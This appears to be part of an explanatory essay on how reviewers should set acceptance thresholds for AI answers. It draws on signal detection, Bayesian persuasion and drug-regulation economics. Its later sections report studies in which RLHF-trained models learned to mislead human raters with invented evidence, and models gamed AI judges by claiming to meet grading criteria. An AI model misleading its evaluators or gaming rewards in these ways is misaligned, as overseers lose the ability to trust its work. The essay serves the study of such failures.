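$$w\,[\,qr - (1-q)\,a\,] > \alpha \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{a + \alpha/w}{a + r}$$

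If disagreement has no cost, this is the acceptance threshold *p\**. The harder the person is to persuade, the higher the AI's confidence must be to justify interrupting them.

The method allows different costs for different errors. Suppose a missed disease is three times as bad as a false alarm, which costs 1, and dealing with a disagreement costs 0.2. The table shows how likely the AI must be to be right before it should contradict a doctor:

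| AI's advice | *a* | *r* | No cost of disagreement | Doctor follows half of such advice | Doctor follows a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has the disease | 1 | 3 | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| Patient doesn't have it | 3 | 1 | 75% | 85% | 100% |

The AI should warn of a possible disease even when the warning is probably wrong, but should contradict a doctor's diagnosis of disease only when it is fairly sure. If the doctor follows only a fifth of such advice, contradicting the diagnosis is never worth the effort.

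The researchers tested their advisor in simulations based on real data and observed patterns in how people take advice. It added more value than advisors trained only to be accurate and avoided making decisions worse. But the method needs records of each person's past decisions, and it assumes that someone's chance of accepting advice depends on the two confidence levels, not on whether the advice is right. A person with good judgment about the AI would benefit from hearing more of its advice than this rule allows.

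### Letting the AI decline to answer

An AI can decline to answer questions it is unsure about, but the usual tests give it little reason to. They score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise its score. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

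The penalty is *a* and the point lost by declining is *r*, so the AI does best to answer only when its chance of being right is above

$$p^* = \frac{t/(1-t)}{t/(1-t) + 1} = t$$

The programmer, whose cost ratio is 9, should set a target of 90%, which means a wrong answer loses 9 points. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is equivalent to a target of zero. Because the target is in the instructions, users with different cost ratios can set different targets, and a single model can be tested at all of them.

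At least some models can adjust in this way. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B declined more questions when its confidence was lower or its instructions set a higher threshold. Without a stated threshold, it tended to decline only when its confidence fell below about 39%. That default would suit a user for whom a wrong answer is about 0.6 times as bad as a missed right one, but it would be too low for users to whom wrong answers do more harm.

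When an AI declines some questions, it changes the base rate of right answers among those it still gives. Suppose the AI declines 100 of the reviewer's 1,000 questions, and half of the withheld answers would have been wrong. Of the 900 answers left, 850 are right, and the reviewer's best criterion falls from 0 to −0.4. The reviewer should therefore accept these answers more readily, but people may not make that adjustment.

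In October 2026, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues reported an experiment on how people respond to an AI that sometimes withholds advice (*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*). Their 455 participants made eight financial decisions, choosing for themselves before seeing any advice. One group's AI advised them every time. The other group learned that their AI would advise selectively, and it gave no advice on two decisions chosen at random. For the last two decisions, both groups received advice under the same rules.

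| Participants | Accepted when the AI always advised | Accepted when it sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own expertise highly (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop for everyone else was not statistically significant, but the difference between the groups' responses was. The two changes almost exactly cancel when averaged over all participants, so the average alone would have shown no effect.

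The self-rated experts seem to have tired of constant advice. When their own choice was wrong, those whose AI always gave advice accepted its correction 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Those whose AI sometimes declined to advise kept accepting corrections more than 60% of the time. They also reported less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance. People's self-rated expertise, rather than their actual accuracy, predicted how they responded.

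The AI always gave good advice and declined at random, so the experiment measures people's reaction to the declining separately from any improvement in the advice. But because there was no bad advice to reject, the experiment can't show whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The self-rated experts may just have become more willing to accept any advice. That would help with an AI that withholds its doubtful answers but would be risky with one that doesn't.

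### When another AI does the reviewing

Some organizations have a second AI model check the first one's work, often giving it an account of how the first model did the work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether longer accounts make the checking models easier to fool. Five AI models judged restaurant recommendations for users with several requirements. Each recommendation either met every requirement or broke exactly one, and when it broke one, the customer reviews shown always included one that revealed the problem. The account ranged from nothing to a detailed description of the checks supposedly made.

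Reviewers caught about 99% of the bad recommendations whether or not they saw an account. But they rejected 60% of the good recommendations when they saw a detailed account, compared with 39% when they saw none. Chen, Zheng and colleagues count a rejection as the signal, so their criterion has the opposite sign to the one used here. With the sign reversed, it rises from 0.9 to 1.6, while *d′* stays between about 2.4 and 2.7. The detailed accounts therefore acted much like a warning, making reviewers more likely to reject recommendations without much changing how well they told good ones from bad.

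In the calculation, half of the recommendations are wrong, and the detailed account breaks even when a false acceptance is about 15 times as bad as a false rejection. If 90% were right, the break-even ratio would be about 135.

The effect varied greatly between models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B went from rejecting 58% of good recommendations to nearly all of them, while two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models changed little. Much of the problem came from the display, which did not show which restaurant each customer review was about. Labeling each review with its restaurant cut false rejections by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three most affected models when they saw the longest account. Even with the labels, those three rejected more good recommendations as the accounts became more detailed, often because no customer review confirmed that a requirement was met.

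No people took part, so these results do not directly describe human reviewers. People in Kim and colleagues' experiment had the opposite response to explanations and accepted more answers. An organization that uses both kinds of reviewer should therefore test the same display on each, using both answers known to be right and answers known to be wrong.

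## What if the AI is trained to win acceptance?

The calculations so far assume that the AI gives the same answers whatever rule the reviewer follows. That assumption may not hold if someone gains whenever an answer is accepted. A vendor that earns money for each merged patch has a reason to make every patch look right. Developers also train many models on people's ratings, which rewards answers that people approve of, even when they are wrong. The reviewer's rule then affects which answers the reviewer receives and how convincing they look.

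### Evidence chosen to persuade

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how much a sender can gain by choosing what evidence a receiver sees, even if the receiver reasons perfectly and knows what the sender is doing.

Suppose a vendor's AI writes 1,000 patches, of which 600 are right. As before, the programmer loses nine hours by merging a wrong patch and one hour by rejecting a right one, so the acceptance threshold *p\** is 90%. Without further evidence, each patch is 60% likely to be right, so the programmer rejects them all and loses 600 hours rewriting the right ones.

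The vendor can attach the result of a test it chooses to each patch. A perfect test would pass the 600 right patches and nothing else. The vendor gets more patches merged with a looser test that also passes 67 of the 400 wrong ones. A passing patch then has a 600/667, or about 90%, chance of being right, which is just enough for the programmer to merge it. But the 67 wrong patches lose the 600 hours that the right ones save, so the programmer does no better than by rejecting everything.

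The programmer's record would look good, since 93% of the decisions are correct and every rejected patch is wrong. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this pattern holds generally. Under the sender's best strategy, a receiver who does what the sender least wants is certain to be right, and a receiver who is unsure is indifferent between two actions.

Now suppose the programmer announces a higher threshold and sticks to it. If the threshold is *t*, the vendor can pass at most 600(1 − *t*)/*t* wrong patches before the programmer stops merging.

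| Announced threshold | Patches merged | Wrong patches merged | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 667 | 67 | 600 |
| 95% | 632 | 32 | 284 |
| 99% | 606 | 6 | 55 |

With a 95% threshold, the loss falls from 0.60 hours per patch to about 0.28. This is a reason to set a stricter threshold than *p\**, even though the costs of the two mistakes haven't changed. The stricter threshold reduces the loss because it makes the vendor supply better evidence.

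The rule works only if the programmer would reject a patch that is 92% likely to be right. Merging that patch loses 0.72 hours on average and rewriting it loses 0.92, so the programmer will be tempted to merge it. A vendor that expects this will go back to the looser test. The programmer therefore needs a binding commitment made in advance, such as a company policy that the merging software enforces. The rule also works only if the vendor responds to it. One customer among millions has little influence on how a vendor trains its model, but a large buyer or the people who rate answers during training may have a lot.

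Another way to commit is to limit how many answers to accept. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) considers a receiver who announces a quota as well as a minimum standard, and approves the most promising cases first. With a quota of 600 patches, our programmer could keep the 90% standard, and the vendor would gain nothing by passing wrong patches. But the programmer would have to know roughly how many patches are right.

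The example also assumes that the vendor can produce any evidence, up to complete proof, and controls everything the programmer sees. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender doesn't need to know the truth beforehand but must report the result of the chosen test honestly. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) gives conditions under which a sender does just as well by disclosing only favorable results. If the vendor can invent results, a pass is no evidence unless the programmer can check it.

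A very strict threshold is risky when the vendor can't fully tell right patches from wrong ones. Suppose the vendor's best test passes 95% of right patches and 10% of wrong ones, so a patch that passes is at most 93.4% likely to be right. If the programmer commits to a threshold of 93%, the loss falls from 600 hours to about 416, but at 95% no patch can qualify and the loss returns to 600.

### When it costs something to submit

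Economists and statisticians who study drug approval have reached a different rule. A company knows more about its drug than the regulator does, and it must pay for a trial before it can apply. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, showed that a regulator can keep bad products away by making them unprofitable to test. A company with a drug that it knows to be ineffective will not run a trial if

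$$\text{chance of approving an ineffective drug} < \frac{\text{cost of the trial}}{\text{profit from approval}}$$

Neither *a* nor *r* appears in this formula. If no bad drugs arrive, the harm a bad drug would do doesn't affect the best rule. Tetenov estimates the ratio at about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large final trial before approval.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows that a test strict enough to deter companies with ineffective drugs can stop deterring them when approval becomes more profitable. In its example, a trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average.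 With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective. Cutting the chance of a false approval to 0.5% would make the trial unprofitable for that company again.

This strictness leads the regulator to reject some effective drugs. If the trial results follow bell curves, Bates and colleagues' figures imply a sensitivity of about 2.5. We can use that to calculate how many effective drugs pass when the false-approval rate is just low enough to deter companies from submitting ineffective ones.

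| Profit from approval | Highest false-approval rate that deters | Effective drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 89% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 56% |

A rule that suits the second drug can deter a company that has a good drug with a small market. If approval is worth $15 million and the trial costs $10 million, a company with an effective drug will apply when the test passes 80% of such drugs, because it expects $12 million. Under the 1% rule it expects about $8.5 million, so it won't apply.

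*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) counts it as a false rejection when a company never submits an effective product. In the paper's model, companies also choose how large a trial to run, and the regulator weighs both kinds of mistake, so the best threshold is not the strictest possible and does not depend on deterrence alone. Using data on three major categories of drugs, the paper found that the customary 5% level fits products with about the median revenue. A regulator that ignored missing applications would see few mistakes in its files and could easily conclude that a stricter rule was better.

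These models can explain thresholds that look too strict for one person deciding alone. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, Tetenov (2014) notes that under a simple rule for weighing errors, a 5% test implies that a false approval is 19 times as bad as a false rejection, and a 1% test implies that it is 99 times as bad. A regulator who believes neither ratio might still choose such a test, because they expect to receive an almost unlimited number of bad proposals if those proposals have a fair chance of approval.

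AI answers cost very little to produce, so a strict threshold alone would deter wrong answers only if it were extreme. Suppose a vendor earns $50 for each merged patch and spends 10 cents producing one. To make wrong patches unprofitable, the programmer would have to accept fewer than 0.2% of them. A programmer with a sensitivity of 1.5 would then have to reject about 92% of the right patches too.

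It may be better to make the vendor pay for wrong patches. Suppose the programmer's company audits a random 10% of merged patches, and for each wrong one it withholds payment and charges the vendor $450. A wrong patch then earns the vendor nothing on average, even if it always gets merged. But a vendor that is unsure about its patches would still submit one that is 50% likely to be right. The charge would have to be $4,950 to make the vendor hold back every patch that is less than 90% likely to be right. Tetenov's simplest model avoids this problem by assuming that applicants know whether their products are good.

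### When the reviewer can check only some claims

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who can check one of a speaker's two claims. The speaker knows whether the claims are true and wants the listener to accept the request either way. The listener wants to accept justified requests and reject the rest.

In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, each of two qualities has a score between 0 and 1, every combination is equally likely, and the request is justified if the scores add up to at least 1. For a patch, the scores might measure speed and memory use. A listener who always checks speed and accepts scores of at least 1/2 makes the wrong decision 25% of the time. If the speaker may choose which score to prove, and the listener requires at least 2/3, the listener is wrong only 16.7% of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule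 does better.

The required score rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because the speaker will naturally present the better score. A reviewer who lets an AI choose its own supporting evidence should likewise demand more from it than from evidence picked at random. Unequal costs raise the standard further. If the reviewer keeps this kind of rule, with one required score *z* for whichever quality the speaker proves, the best value is

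$$z = \frac{a + r}{a + 2r}$$

With the programmer's costs, that threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. The loss per 1,000 patches is then about 409 hours, compared with 1,056 at a threshold of 2/3 and 500 for rejecting every patch.

Sometimes it is better for the reviewer to hear two claims and then choose at random which one to check. Suppose an answer is right only if two claims in it are true. Checking one at random never leads the reviewer to reject a right answer, and it catches a wrong answer at least half the time. The mistakes therefore cost at most (1 − π)*a*/2 per answer, while rejecting everything costs π*r*. With a cost ratio of 9 and a negligible cost of checking, the random check beats rejecting everything whenever at least 82% of answers are right. Accepting every answer unchecked beats rejecting everything only if at least 90% are right.

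The AI's maker must not be able to predict which claim the reviewer will check, because then only that claim would need to be true. Glazer and Rubinstein show that their best rules work without the listener committing to them in advance, because the speaker can respond in a way that makes following the rule the listener's best choice. Such rules are therefore easier to keep than a promise to reject patches that are 92% likely to be right.

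### Training on approval

The models above describe a company that deliberately chooses its evidence. Training could produce a similar result without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate an AI's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the AI to give answers with high predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, training can make such answers more common.

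Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models, which today's systems have long surpassed, to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences and the other on judgments of similar answers.

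| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | All answers misjudged, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks. People didn't become careless either, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. But the story model's wrong answers now came with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The reward for programs had been passing the two simplest tests. After training, wrong programs were harder to read, and more of them passed the few simple tests that the students wrote.

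We can roughly estimate sensitivity and criterion from these figures if we assume that about half of the story answers and 35% of the programs were right. For stories with the general reward, sensitivity fell from about 0.5 to 0.1, and the criterion fell from about −0.15 to −0.6. For programs, sensitivity fell from about 0.9 to 0.3, and the criterion moved from slightly above zero to slightly below it.

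The criterion can fall even if people haven't relaxed their standards, because it is measured from a midpoint that rises when wrong answers look better. If wrong answers look better by half a standard deviation and the person keeps the same threshold for accepting them, *d′* falls by 0.5 and *c* by 0.25. This could account for most of the shift in the programming task.

Suppose this happens to the reviewer with 1,000 answers, 900 of them right. False acceptances rise from 23 to 40, false rejections stay at 204, and the total time lost rises from 408 to 565 hours. The best response is to move the line up to the new midpoint, but this only reduces the total to 555 hours. The stricter rule recovers just 10 of the 157 additional hours because the training has already happened and the rule no longer affects which answers arrive. *p\** is still 90%, and the reviewer most needs to change how much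 weight to give a convincing appearance.

### How well the finding has held up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. The software cut the stories so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models received no story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

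Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward with a newer model, full stories and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose. When they went back to the cut-off stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human judgments or retrain the programming model, whose task descriptions were also cut off in about 30% of cases. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, because human raters often can't read everything either.

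The rise in false acceptance from 47% to 70% is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF. It is better evidence about training in which the truth barely affects the reward. One of Wen and colleagues' comparisons supports this reading. When they rewarded the models for being right, accuracy improved and false acceptance rose much less. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

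*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) confirms parts of this in tests of 19 language models with 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training models specifically to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting increased it by up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. The goal was persuasion rather than approval, and the experiments measured changes in opinion, so they don't give a rate of false acceptance.

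Other recent experiments replaced the human rater with an AI judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned rewards when the judge answered "Yes" to questions about its solutions. The model's accuracy improved at first, but with much longer training it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to produce wrong solutions that got a "Yes." *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder version, in which answers increasingly claimed to meet the grading criteria and could get high scores even when the requested derivation was missing. The researchers regraded such answers with instructions to ignore these claims and quote the text that met each criterion.

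AI judges can be swayed by things that wouldn't sway a person. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested how AI judges and reward models respond to length, structure, jargon, vagueness and similar features. The models' preferences conflicted with those of most people in 39.4% of comparisons. A model that learns to persuade an AI judge may therefore fail to fool a human reviewer, so we can't infer from these experiments how far human sensitivity would fall.

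*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on the reviewer's threshold, which is to give the evaluator the true answers to a small share of the training questions. Accuracy did not collapse when that share was 10%, or even 1%.
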